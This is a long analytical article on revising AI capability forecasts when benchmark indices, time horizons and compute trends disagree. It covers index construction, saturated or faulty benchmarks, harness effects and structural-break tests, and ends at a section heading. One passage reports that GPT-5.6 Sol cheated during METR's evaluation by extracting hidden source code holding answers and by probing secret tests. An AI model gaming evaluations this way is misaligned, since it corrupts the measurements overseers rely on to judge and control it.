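# Updating AI capability forecasts when benchmark and scaling indicators conflict

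## What the indicators measure and how they come to disagree

AI capability forecasts are estimates of what AI systems will be able to do by some future date. Governments and companies want them for planning, and researchers often make them by extrapolating a quantity that has been measured for several years. The systems in question are large general-purpose models, such as OpenAI's GPT series, Anthropic's Claude and Google DeepMind's Gemini.

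Capability indicators measure what models can do. They include test scores, indices built from many test scores, and the length of task that a model can complete. Scaling indicators measure what goes into models, mainly computing power and how skilfully developers use it. The two tend to move together, since developers who put more into training usually get better models. But scores may start to rise faster in a year when computing power grows no faster than before, and a forecaster who extends the trend in scores will then get a different forecast for 2027 from one who extends the trend in computing power. How to revise a forecast when this happens depends a good deal on how each indicator is produced.

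### Scores, the index and the time horizon

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as a few hundred mathematics problems, with a rule for marking them. A model's score is usually the share it gets right. Weak models all score near 0% and strong ones near 100%, so any single benchmark can distinguish between models for only a short period. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) points out that most benchmarks reach their ceiling within years or even months. Two models tested on different benchmarks also have no common score.

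The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is an attempt to get round both problems. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, computes it from 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, and gives each model a single number. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners have long needed to compare pupils who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* assigns every model a capability C, and every benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and relates them like this:

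expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

This is a logistic curve, an S-shape that runs from 0% to 100%. The score depends on capability and difficulty only through the gap between them. When the gap is zero, the model should score 50%, and the slope determines how fast the score changes on either side of that point. Epoch's example uses WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, which both have a difficulty of 145.4.

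| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

The entry for a model at 150 can be checked by hand. The model is 4.6 points above the benchmark's difficulty, 4.6 times 0.21 is 0.97, and the formula converts 0.97 to 72%. The same formula gives a model at 167 about 99% on ARC-AGI and a model at 175 a little under 100%, so an eight-point difference in capability barely changes the score. At the top of the scale, an ECI value therefore depends mainly on the hardest benchmarks and on how many of them Epoch has results for.

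Nobody has run every model on every benchmark. For the paper behind the index, Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairs. Shared benchmarks make up for the missing scores. If an old model took an easy test and a middling one, and a new model took the middling test and a hard one, the middling test links the two models and the other two tests. The method estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once by finding the values that best reproduce the scores.

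That leaves the scale undetermined. Adding ten points to every model and every benchmark changes no prediction, and neither does multiplying all the distances by a constant and dividing the slopes by it. Epoch therefore sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Every other model's score has a sizable margin of error relative to those two. In Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026, Claude Fable 5 has a score of 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8. It held the record over GPT-5.5 Pro by less than one point.

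Epoch fits the ECI to benchmark scores alone, without using release dates or computing power. The method therefore doesn't force the ECI and training compute to rise together, and if they diverge, the divergence is evidence about the world or about the measurements. The index also simplifies by reducing a model's ability to one number, as Ho and colleagues concede. Some models are better at code than at images, and others the reverse. Epoch publishes separate scores for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity on the same scale. Epoch AI explains that a mathematics score of 160 means a model does as well on mathematics benchmarks as one would expect of a model whose general ECI is 160.

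Anthropic keeps its own version of the ECI, the AECI, which also covers models it has not released. The web note *Epoch AI* says the AECI copies Epoch's method and adds hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal to Anthropic. Few results connect these internal tests with the public ones, so values on the two indices are not directly comparable.

A time horizon expresses a model's ability as a length of human working time, which is easy to picture. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, takes a collection of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long a skilled person needs for each. It then runs a model on the tasks and plots the success rate against task length, using a logarithmic scale for length so that each doubling takes up the same distance. The success rate generally falls as tasks get longer. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, and the time horizon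 is the task length at which the curve crosses a chosen success rate.

Suppose a model's success curve passes through 80% at half an hour, 50% at two hours and 20% at eight hours. Its 50% time horizon is two hours and its 80% time horizon is half an hour. Both come from the same runs, so a horizon means little without its success rate. These times are how long the tasks take a human. The model may finish a two-hour task in four minutes, or fail at an awkward ten-minute one.

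An ECI point has no such everyday meaning, but the two scales do line up to some extent. When Epoch AI launched the index, it said that a gain of 5 points seemed to correspond roughly to one doubling of METR's time horizon. Ho and colleagues tested the connection more formally. They fitted a straight line from estimated capability to the logarithm of the horizon on about 60% of the models, checked it on the rest, and reported an R² of 0.85 (1 would be a perfect fit). If the rule of thumb still held, a trend of 14 ECI points a year would mean a doubling every four months or so. But it is a correlation among the models of that period, and nothing in how either indicator is constructed guarantees that it will continue.

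### From training compute to useful work

The basic input indicator is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). It rises when developers use more chips or run them for longer. Algorithmic efficiency rises when better architectures, data and training procedures mean that the same number of operations produces more capability than it did a year earlier. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date. If training compute triples in a year while efficiency rises sixfold, effective compute rises eighteenfold.

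The sixfold figure is not plucked from the air. Ho and colleagues relate capability to training compute with a short equation:

C = k log F + b

Here F is training compute in FLOP, k is the return to more compute, and b is the quality of the methods. C is on the paper's original scale, where GPT-4.5 has 2.09 and GPT-5 has 2.65; Epoch later rescaled it into ECI points. The estimate of k comes from three families of Meta's LLaMA models. Meta trained each family with one recipe at several sizes, so differences within a family should come from compute and not from better methods. The average k was 0.168. Using that value to calculate b for every other model shows that b rose by 0.297 a year among record-setting models. A developer could therefore reach the same capability each year with about a sixth of the previous year's compute, because e^(0.297/0.168) is about 6.

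The estimate is less reliable than its derivation might suggest. The three families gave quite different values of k, and the resulting estimates range from no saving to a fiftyfold saving per year. Algorithmic efficiency is also calculated as a remainder, with b including any rise in scores that training compute does not account for. A forecaster can therefore always reconcile fast-rising scores with slow-growing compute by assuming that efficiency improved, but the equation cannot show whether it did or whether it will keep improving.

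Inference compute, the computation a model uses while answering rather than during training, can be part of that remainder. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers now let models spend more of it on intermediate steps before the final answer, with especially large gains on hard problems in mathematics, software engineering and science. Models that work this way are called reasoning models. Since F in the equation counts only training compute, a model that scores better by working longer on each question looks like a model with better algorithms. Its score also depends on how much computation the tester allowed.

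Training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency gives effective compute. Effective compute and inference compute together determine benchmark scores, which are supposed to indicate how well a model can do useful work. That last relationship may be the weakest, because most jobs are less tidy than benchmark tasks and have no marking scheme. In November 2026 Epoch AI published a trial of six models on real tasks from its own office. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six, which included the two models then at the top of the ECI, met the standard Epoch applies to an employee.

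A forecast can start at any link of this chain. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, sorts existing methods into groups that fit the chain fairly well. Compute-centric models start with the inputs. They project chips, investment and training runs, and then need some way to convert compute into capability. Trend extrapolation starts in the middle, with the scores, and skips that conversion. Surveys mostly start at the far end, by asking experts when machines will do people's work.

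Extrapolating from past scores requires fewer assumptions than projecting from compute, but it leaves out the causes of progress. A trend line through past scores has no term for chip supply, so it cannot predict the slowdown that a shortage would cause. A compute projection can account for a shortage, but only if it converts compute to capability correctly, and the range from no saving to a fiftyfold saving shows how uncertain that conversion is.

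The outcome a forecast predicts matters at least as much. In the expert survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task is 2047. The median date for the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to put the machines to work, is 2116, 69 years later.

### Three disagreements

Indicators can contradict each other at any of several links. Three cases are common, and a forecaster should suspect different things in each.

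Scores can rise faster than the inputs predict. Ho and colleagues tested this in retrospect by fitting a straight line to the record-setting models of the years before September 2024 and extending it. The line assumes that whatever had driven progress, mainly growing training runs and steadily improving methods, would continue at the same pace. The forecast came out somewhat too low over the following year. They attribute the miss to reasoning models, which arrived in September 2024, and say they chose that start date because it was the worst possible one. More strikingly, GPT-5 scored 12 ECI points higher than GPT-4.5, even though Epoch estimates that OpenAI probably used less compute to train it. A gain like this may come from an input that nobody was counting.

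Inputs can also grow while scores appear to stall, and whether they have stalled depends on which models are compared. OpenAI introduced GPT-4.5 in February 2025 as its largest model so far. Its ECI in Epoch AI's data is 137.6, below the 142.7 of o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI had released two months earlier. But GPT-4.5 set a record among non-reasoning models, scoring nearly 9 points above GPT-4o, released the previous May, and about 2 points above Epoch's trend line for such models. The added compute produced roughly the gain it had produced before. Someone tracking only the overall record would have seen no gain from this very large training run, because reasoning models had already raised that record above GPT-4.5's score.

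Two capability indicators can also disagree with each other, even when compute is not involved. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra went straight to the top of the ECI after its release in September 2026. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives it a score of 166, against 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models and publishes its own index, found at launch that Astra performed similarly to GPT-5.6 Sol at a higher price, according to the summary in OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks*.

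Then Artificial Analysis changed its index twice in about a week. TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı* gives the scores under each edition. In the edition in use at launch, Fable 5.1 led Astra by 66 to 61. The next edition dropped a benchmark on which models had reached the ceiling and added new ones, and the lead shrank to 57 against 55. A third edition added more tests of command-line work and office automation, and both models scored 53. By then Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a gain of 6 points for Astra over GPT-5.6 Sol, so the change in benchmarks had also changed the verdict on whether Astra was a step forward.

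The disagreement between the ECI and the other index also appears within Epoch's own breakdown. Astra's mathematics score of 170 is a record, but Lee finds that it trails Fable 5.1 in software engineering, 164 to 167. An index that gave mathematics more weight would put Astra further ahead, and one made only of software tasks would rank it second. When two capability indicators disagree, their lists of tasks are therefore the obvious place to look for an explanation, and it would be wrong to conclude that the ECI was right all along and the other index was slow to catch up.

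### The running forecast

The remaining steps use one worked example, a forecast of the highest ECI of any model on 31 December 2027. The forecaster makes a first estimate on 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra. Astra's ECI is then 167, the highest so far.

For the trend the forecaster can go to Epoch AI, whose analysts fitted a straight line to the frontier records among reasoning models. A frontier record is a model that scored higher than every model released before it. There were 13 of them between September 2024 and June 2026, and the line through them rises by 14 points a year. (The line for models without reasoning rises by 6; the change of slope is a subject of its own.) From 3 September 2026 to 31 December 2027 there are 484 days, or 1.325 years. The baseline is then

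167 + 14 × 1.325 ≈ 185.6

The forecast is for a further rise of 18.6 points, slightly less than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. It uses benchmark scores and no compute figures. It assumes only that whatever produced the record scores of the last two years will continue at the same rate, which a conflicting scaling indicator would give reason to doubt.

The forecast depends on whether it starts from Astra's score or from Epoch's trend line. Astra's score of 167 is 1.7 points above the line, which is at 165.3 on 3 September, and well inside the 90% range of 162.0 to 170.8 that Epoch's method gives for a new record on that date. A forecaster who regards the 1.7 points as luck would start from the line and end up near 184. The line also describes new records on the day they come out, whereas the question asks for the record standing on a given day. The 13 records came 53 days apart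 on average, and allowing for the uneven gaps, the record standing on a random day would be about a month old. Correcting for this lowers the forecast by roughly another point.

The baseline leaves out both corrections because it is easier to check without them and a point or two is small compared with the uncertainty. Epoch's 90% range for a new record on 1 January 2027, a year before the question closes, already runs from 166.2 to 176.4.

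The forecaster must specify which edition of the index to use. Epoch AI re-estimates all the values together whenever new results come in, so a model's score can move even if nobody has tested it again, and it warns that it may also revisit the two anchor values. Scores have already shifted. GPT-5.6 Sol has 161.1 in the data of 1 September and 162 in Lee's analysis of Astra, and Astra itself has 166 there instead of 167. Starting from 166 would lower the baseline to 184.6.

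Forecasting sites have run into the same problem. On the prediction market Manifold, the person who settles the question *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* must use the latest official scores at the end of the year, but may adjust them if their meaning has changed. This is workable, but it makes the question partly a bet on Epoch's future methods and on one person's judgement.

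The running forecast instead stays on the scale of early September 2026, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130, GPT-5 at 150 and Astra at 167. If Epoch later moves the anchors, the forecaster can take the models that appear in both editions, fit a straight line from their new scores to their old ones, and use it to convert the new record to the old scale. A change in the list of benchmarks is harder to undo because it can change the order of the models, which no straight line with a positive slope can restore. The forecaster should therefore save the benchmark list with the forecast when making it.

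## Checking whether the disagreement is a measurement fault

On 5 November 2026, two months after the first forecast, METR published a review of how fast Anthropic's models were improving. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports the main result, that since October 2025 the company's scores on its own index, the AECI, had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was sure that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. The forecaster with 185.6 on file now has conflicting indicators, because the scores are speeding up and an important input is not.

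Before changing a forecast, it helps to check whether measurement error caused the conflict. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) treats a benchmark score as the joint result of the model's ability, the benchmark version, how testers prompt and equip the model, how much computation they allow it, and how they mark its answers. The last four can change while the model stays the same. The compute figure behind the scaling indicator may also be a guess. It makes sense to start with checks that take minutes, such as reading the benchmark's change log.

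### Revised tests

In January 2026 METR revised the tasks behind its time horizons, adding 73, removing 15 and altering 53 (METR, 2026). The suite grew from 170 tasks to 228, and the number of tasks of eight hours or longer rose from 14 to 31. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, mainly because estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 dropped by 35% and 57% while those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. A forecaster who compared the old and new doubling times without reading the announcement would have concluded that progress had sped up by a quarter.

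The choice of suite also affects comparisons between two models. From GPT-5 to Opus 4.5, the horizon rose 2.1-fold on the old suite and 1.5-fold on the new one. Taking the GPT-5 figure from the old suite and the Opus 4.5 figure from the new one would give a 2.3-fold rise.

Costa measured the change of scale in an audit of the public record up to 12 August 2026. Seven systems had a horizon on both suites. Costa took the base-2 logarithm of each horizon, so that one unit is one doubling, and fitted a straight line from the old values to the new. A slope of 1 would mean that the revision had multiplied every horizon by the same factor, which leaves the doubling time alone. The slope came out at 1.206 (95% CI 1.021–1.390). One doubling on the old suite then corresponds to 1.206 doublings on the new one, a factor of 2.3 instead of 2, and the doubling time shrinks accordingly:

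new doubling time = old doubling time / slope = 165 / 1.206 ≈ 137 days

This is close to the 131 days METR got by refitting the trend. But the ends of Costa's interval give 162 and 119 days, so the change of scale could account for almost none of the difference or more than all of it.

The slope also depends on very few models. METR's January table lists seven with both values, probably the same seven, and a line through those has a slope of about 1.26. Without the two GPT-4 versions, the slope drops to about 1.03. Costa's sensitivity test gets slopes from 1.126 to 1.275, but it removes one system at a time, so it never removes both GPT-4 versions. The revision seems mostly to have lowered the values for older models. That can't be the full explanation, though, because METR's doubling time since 2024, a period that excludes both GPT-4 versions, also fell from 109 days to 89. METR re-estimated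 only 14 of its 33 models, and the smaller sample may have contributed.

Costa's paper is a single-author preprint, and its percentages describe the 62 systems selected for it, not the whole field. Costa acknowledges that the comparison of seven systems could reliably detect only slopes that differ from 1 by about 25% or more, and that detecting a 10% difference would take around 31 systems.

The remedy is to use one version throughout, or to convert between versions using models that appear in both, as the running forecast does for the ECI. Forecasters will soon have to do this again for METR's horizons. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), it adds tasks that would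 take people far longer than those in the original suite, and more open-ended ones. Horizons from the enlarged suite do not belong on the same trend line as the old values.

### Tests near their ceiling

A benchmark close to its ceiling makes progress look slower than it is. MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on subjects from law to genetics, is the standard example. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) puts its practical ceiling near 93%, because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors. Since 2024 the leading models have all scored between 88% and 93%. These scores show only that the test has too few hard questions left to measure further progress, even though they look like stagnation when compared with growing training compute.

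Time horizon estimates can go wrong for a different reason. If a model solves nearly all the longest tasks, those tasks can't establish the upper limit of its ability, so the estimate can land almost anywhere above a certain point. METR estimated the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR's Joel Becker told Timothy Lee that adding or removing a single task might have moved the estimate, which he remembered as 14.5 hours, to about 8 or 20 hours.

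METR (2026) examined how much other reasonable choices would change the same estimate. Using only METR's private tasks lowered the estimate for Opus 4.6 from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the difference came from a few public machine-learning optimisation problems, a type of work at which Opus 4.6 does especially well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of these problems.

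The task lengths are uncertain too. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks and estimated the rest, and about 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. The lengths of the tasks listed as longest are likely to be overestimates, because an estimate that is too high moves a task up the list. Correcting for this could lower the Opus 4.6 figure by 25–40%, though METR warns against relying on that range.

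The chart in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a notice since May 2026 that values above 16 hours are unreliable. In January, before Opus 4.6 came out, one of the original time-horizon paper's main authors had already written in a note for METR (2026) that many people overstated the precision of the measurements. The presence or absence of a steep rise in horizons during 2026 is therefore weak evidence about whether progress has sped up.

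### Changes in protocol and scoring

Benchmark results also depend on decisions that the test's name doesn't reveal. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted its success curves. The calculation contained an extra term that penalised steep curves, so all of them came out slightly too flat. METR explains that this moved the 50% point towards longer tasks for strong models and tended to move it towards shorter tasks for weak ones. The mistake therefore exaggerated the growth in horizons from weak to strong models. Correcting it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

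The fitting method still gives odd results at the top of the range. Opus 4.6 occasionally fails tasks that take a person less than 15 minutes. When METR replaced those failures with successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled. Failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, and because the suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours to constrain the curve at the far end, a shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. A forecaster who sees the 50% horizon move should check the 80% horizon as well.

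A more serious problem came in June 2026, when METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had run in the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer, and in others it hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what the secret tests were. METR (2026) normally counts cheating attempts as failures, which gave a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours (95% CI 5 to 40). Excluding them gave 71 hours (13 to 11,400), and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR considered none of the three a robust measurement.

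METR nevertheless concluded that the model's software and research skills were not far beyond those of its rivals. It based this on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That is a sensible way to judge one model, but forecasters cannot count the assessment as independent evidence that the trend is continuing, because it already relies on the trend.

The software around a model can affect its score as much as the marking does. This software, called a harness, presents the task, stores the model's notes and carries out its actions. ARC-AGI-3, a successor to ARC-AGI, uses interactive environments that people can solve completely. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), published the day the model came out, reports a score of 62.7% on the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% on a second harness with context-management features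 that OpenAI had designed. On a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope of 0.21, the ECI formula would put those scores about 30 points apart, or two years of progress at the current trend. One benchmark among 41 won't shift the index by that much, but a forecaster who compares an older model on the first harness with a newer one on the second is measuring the difference between the harnesses as well as between the models.

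Harness effects can be small. When METR changed its evaluation software in January, it ran three models on the new suite with both the old and the new system. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 116 minutes with one and 119 with the other, and the other two models' horizons also barely changed. If testers have run a few models both ways like this, the forecaster doesn't need to worry about the harness. Otherwise, the forecaster can compare only figures from the same harness with the same limit on inference compute.

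### Faulty items

Some benchmarks contain questions with wrong answers or broken marking. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software repairs, was for a time the most closely watched test of coding ability. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the problems that models often failed. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* that at least 59.4% of these, or about 82 problems, had tests that rejected correct solutions. If those tests rejected every correct solution, a model that solved all 500 problems correctly would score about 84%.

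OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. Broken tests lower scores, while problems seen in training raise them. A forecaster who doesn't know the size of each effect can't correct the trend and is better off dropping the benchmark. Epoch AI now rates the benchmark as flawed (*SWE-bench Verified*, 2026).

FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, had errors on a similar scale. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes a revision that addressed errors in 42% of all the problems. Here the change in scores is far too large for the errors to explain. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that the best model scored about 5% on the hardest tier in July 2025, and that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set in September 2026. Even if 42% of the original problems in that tier could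 not have been marked correct, the early score would have been about 9% of the sound problems, still far below nearly 98%. It is harder to say how fast models improved between those dates, because the top score is now close to the maximum.

### Unknown inputs

Checking whether scores conflict with compute requires a compute estimate, which is often missing. Of the 62 systems in Costa's audit, 27 are closed, meaning that the developer doesn't release the trained model. Nineteen of these have no public estimate of training compute, including every closed model from 2026 in the sample. All 35 open-weight systems, which anyone can download, have a compute estimate, but none has a METR horizon. Only seven of the 62 systems have both a compute estimate and a METR horizon.

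Those seven are also a poor guide to the rest. They cluster in time and all come from closed developers, and Costa points out that whether a figure is missing elsewhere depends on who built the model and when. Filling the gaps with an average would mean assuming that companies which stopped publishing their figures went on spending as before. The shortage is less severe for the ECI, which also covers open-weight models, but most of the models that set the record lack figures. When someone claims that scores have risen faster than compute at the frontier, it helps to check whether the compute figure comes from a developer, an outside estimate or an extended trend line.

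METR's November report has a different version of this problem, because METR saw figures from Anthropic that the public did not. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the material could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of it had several plausible interpretations. METR's statement that compute did not grow faster is much better than a guess, since METR saw the figures, but an outsider can't repeat the calculation.

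### Shared causes of error

When two indicators point the same way, it is tempting to count them as two pieces of evidence. They may be closer to one. Costa counted 71 quantitative results in the audited record, and 52 of them (73.2%) came from METR's time-horizon programme. Squaring each source's share and adding up the squares gives 0.542, and the inverse of that is 1.85. The record has at least 16 sources, but it is about as concentrated as if fewer than two had contributed equally. A mistake in METR's task lengths would affect all 52 results at once, however many models they cover. (How much to discount correlated evidence is a question of weighting.)

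Indicators from different organisations can also share a fault. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares four capability measures and finds strong evidence of acceleration in three, which it attributes to reasoning models. The ECI and METR's time horizon both rise faster from about 2024. In *General capability* (2026), Gregory Lewis argues that this agreement may come from how people build and choose tests.

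Lewis argues that benchmark makers want tests that separate current models, so they write problems in areas where models are improving. Many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning came out during 2024, as reasoning models arrived. Adding them, he argues, tilts the index towards what the new models do best, which is part of why those models' scores rise. He also finds that benchmarks released from 2024 on have slopes about one and a half times as high, on average, as earlier ones. The ECI formula corrects for slope, but it assumes that every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve.

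Something similar could happen inside METR's suite, which combines very short software actions with longer, multi-step tasks. Small differences in per-step reliability produce larger differences in completion rates when every step has to succeed. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes 20 steps in about 36% of attempts, and one at 97% does so in about 54%. Progress at a constant rate would then look faster once models had mastered the short actions and differed mainly on the long tasks. Lewis finds that the bend in METR's trend falls at about that point. If he is right, both indicators sped up in 2024 because both switched to reasoning-heavy tests at about the same time, so neither confirms the other.

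The ECI draws on 41 benchmarks from many different makers, so a fault peculiar to METR, such as a discontinuity between two groups of its tasks, cannot bend the index. But all benchmark makers are under pressure to test whatever current models are getting better at, and that pressure can bias many benchmarks in the same direction.

Lewis's best evidence is probably WeirdML, the only one of Epoch's four measures that shows no acceleration. His account predicts this because WeirdML has a shallow slope. But a real acceleration would also be hardest to detect on a single benchmark with a shallow slope, and Lewis calls the case far from conclusive. A better test would re-estimate the index with the same mix of subjects every year and check whether the acceleration remains.

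The objection matters less for the running forecast, because the question is about the ECI itself, including any tilt in its tests, and the trend of 14 points a year begins after the suspected change in 2024. If benchmark makers carry on as they have, the trend will continue. The shared artefact matters more if the forecaster cites time horizons as confirmation of the ECI, or concludes from either measure that AI systems are becoming useful faster.

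It also matters for the AECI, since Anthropic trains the models and writes most of the tests. According to Infobae, METR concedes that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and could exaggerate real improvement.

### When to stop checking

A forecaster who dislikes a result can always find another possible measurement fault to look for. It helps to express both the conflict and each fault in months of progress. At 1.9 times the old rate, Anthropic's models gained in one year what would previously have taken almost two, so the conflict amounts to about 11 months. For time horizons, one doubling equals about four months at the recent pace.

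| Fault or uncertainty in METR's horizons | Values compared | Months of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Curve-fitting mistake, corrected March 2026 | up to 20% lower | about 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, all tasks or private tasks only | 12.0 or 7.2 hours | about 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, ends of the 95% interval | 5 or 66 hours | about 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating as failure or as success | 11.3 or over 270 hours | over 18 |

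The March correction is much too small to create or remove a conflict of 11 months. The interval for Opus 4.6 is wide enough to hide one, which means that METR's horizons from 2026 can neither confirm nor refute the acceleration at Anthropic. (Part of that uncertainty is common to all models, since they took the same tasks, so the ranking of models is firmer than the interval suggests.)

Forecasters can correct some measurement faults, including mixed versions of a benchmark suite, a score stuck at its ceiling, a new harness used only for the newer models, and a known number of broken items. In each case, they can replace the faulty number with a better one or use a sound benchmark instead. If the indicators then agree, the conflict is resolved and the old forecast stands.

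Wide intervals, undisclosed compute, redacted evidence and a common source widen the error bars on an observation but do not show in which direction it is wrong, so they do not justify declaring the conflict false. The same is true of scoring disputes unless the testers can settle which rule is right, which METR could not do for GPT-5.6 Sol. The forecaster can stop checking once no remaining fault has both a known direction and a size comparable to the conflict. Results that agree with the forecast should get the same checks, because otherwise the forecaster will find flaws only in results that disagree with it.

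Under this rule, the November result stands. One known change in the data is that METR included models Anthropic had not yet released, which raised the speed-up from the 1.7 times Anthropic had published earlier to 1.9. The difference amounts to two or three months. METR's concern about easily checked tasks indicates the direction of a possible error but not its size, and outsiders cannot inspect the internal benchmarks or the compute figures. The forecaster therefore does not dismiss the conflict, but treats 1.9 as less certain than its published interval suggests. The forecaster still has to find out whether the public ECI, which the question is about, has changed pace at all.

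## Testing whether the trend has changed

Anthropic built only one of the 14 reasoning models that have set an ECI record, so a speed-up at Anthropic may not show up in the public index. ECI scores scatter around any trend line, so some recent stretch will nearly always look faster than what came before. The forecaster has to judge whether the change is larger than scatter alone would produce.

### One line or two

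The usual test goes back to the economist Gregory Chow, who published it in 1960. It compares two descriptions of the same data. The first is a single straight line through all the points. For the second, the forecaster splits the data at some date and fits a separate line to each part. Two lines always fit at least as well as one because they have more freedom, and the Chow F-statistic allows for that:

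F = [(S − S₁ − S₂) / k] / [(S₁ + S₂) / (n − 2k)]

S is the sum of squared residuals around the single line, where a residual is a point's vertical distance from the line. S₁ and S₂ are the same sums for the two separate lines. Each line has two parameters, a level and a slope, so k is 2, and n is the number of points. The numerator is the improvement in fit per extra parameter, and the denominator is the scatter that remains around the two lines. If the trend never changed, F should be near 1.

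Epoch AI's table of 1 September 2026 has 13 ECI records by reasoning models, and Astra makes 14. Suppose the forecaster splits them between GPT-5, released in August 2025, and GPT-5 Pro, released on 7 October. A single line through all 14 leaves S = 16.8, and separate lines leave 4.9 and 3.2, so F is (8.7 / 2) / (8.1 / 10), or about 5.4. With 14 points and an unchanged trend, F would exceed 4.1 only 5% of the time and 5.4 less than 3% of the time. The slope is 14.0 points a year before the split and 17.9 after it. The public ECI therefore appears to have sped up in October 2025, the month from which METR dates the speed-up at Anthropic.

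But that split is the best of nine. These are all the splits that leave at least three records on each side:

| First record after the split | Points a year before | Points a year after | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, April 2025 | 14.5 | 15.1 | 0.3 |
| o3-pro, June 2025 | 15.6 | 16.2 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 14.4 | 16.9 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5 Pro, October 2025 | 14.0 | 17.9 | 5.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 12.7 | 17.3 | 3.0 |
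| GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025 | 12.6 | 16.9 | 3.2 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, February 2026 | 13.1 | 17.8 | 2.7 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 | 13.1 | 16.2 | 3.4 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro, April 2026 | 13.4 | 15.1 | 2.6 |

The threshold of 4.1 is valid only if the forecaster chose the date without looking at the scores. Trying nine dates and keeping the best makes a chance result more likely. If the nine tests were independent, at least one would pass the 5% threshold by luck 37% of the time. Neighbouring splits share most of their data, so the real figure is lower, but still well above 5%.

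In 1993 the econometrician Donald Andrews worked out how large the biggest F in such a search tends to be when nothing has changed. For a two-parameter model and a search over the middle 70% of a long series, the 5% threshold rises from 3.0 to about 5.9. His tables don't strictly apply to 14 records plotted against time, because they assume many observations and no variable that trends. A cruder correction is to multiply the p-value by the number of dates tried, which gives an upper limit of about 23% on the p-value for the whole search. By either method, the best split among the ECI records doesn't establish a break.

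The result is fragile even at the ordinary threshold, which a forecaster could fairly argue is the right one because October 2025 came from METR and not from a search. GPT-5 Pro came out a week into October, and moving it to the earlier group lowers F to 3.0. Lee's later analysis gives Astra 166 instead of 167, which alone lowers F to 3.3. The later line also starts 1.6 points below where the earlier line had reached, because GPT-5 Pro barely improved on GPT-5, so some of the steeper slope is catching up. The slope is steeper after the split in all nine rows, which is some evidence of a speed-up, though the rows are far from independent.

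### A break that survives the search

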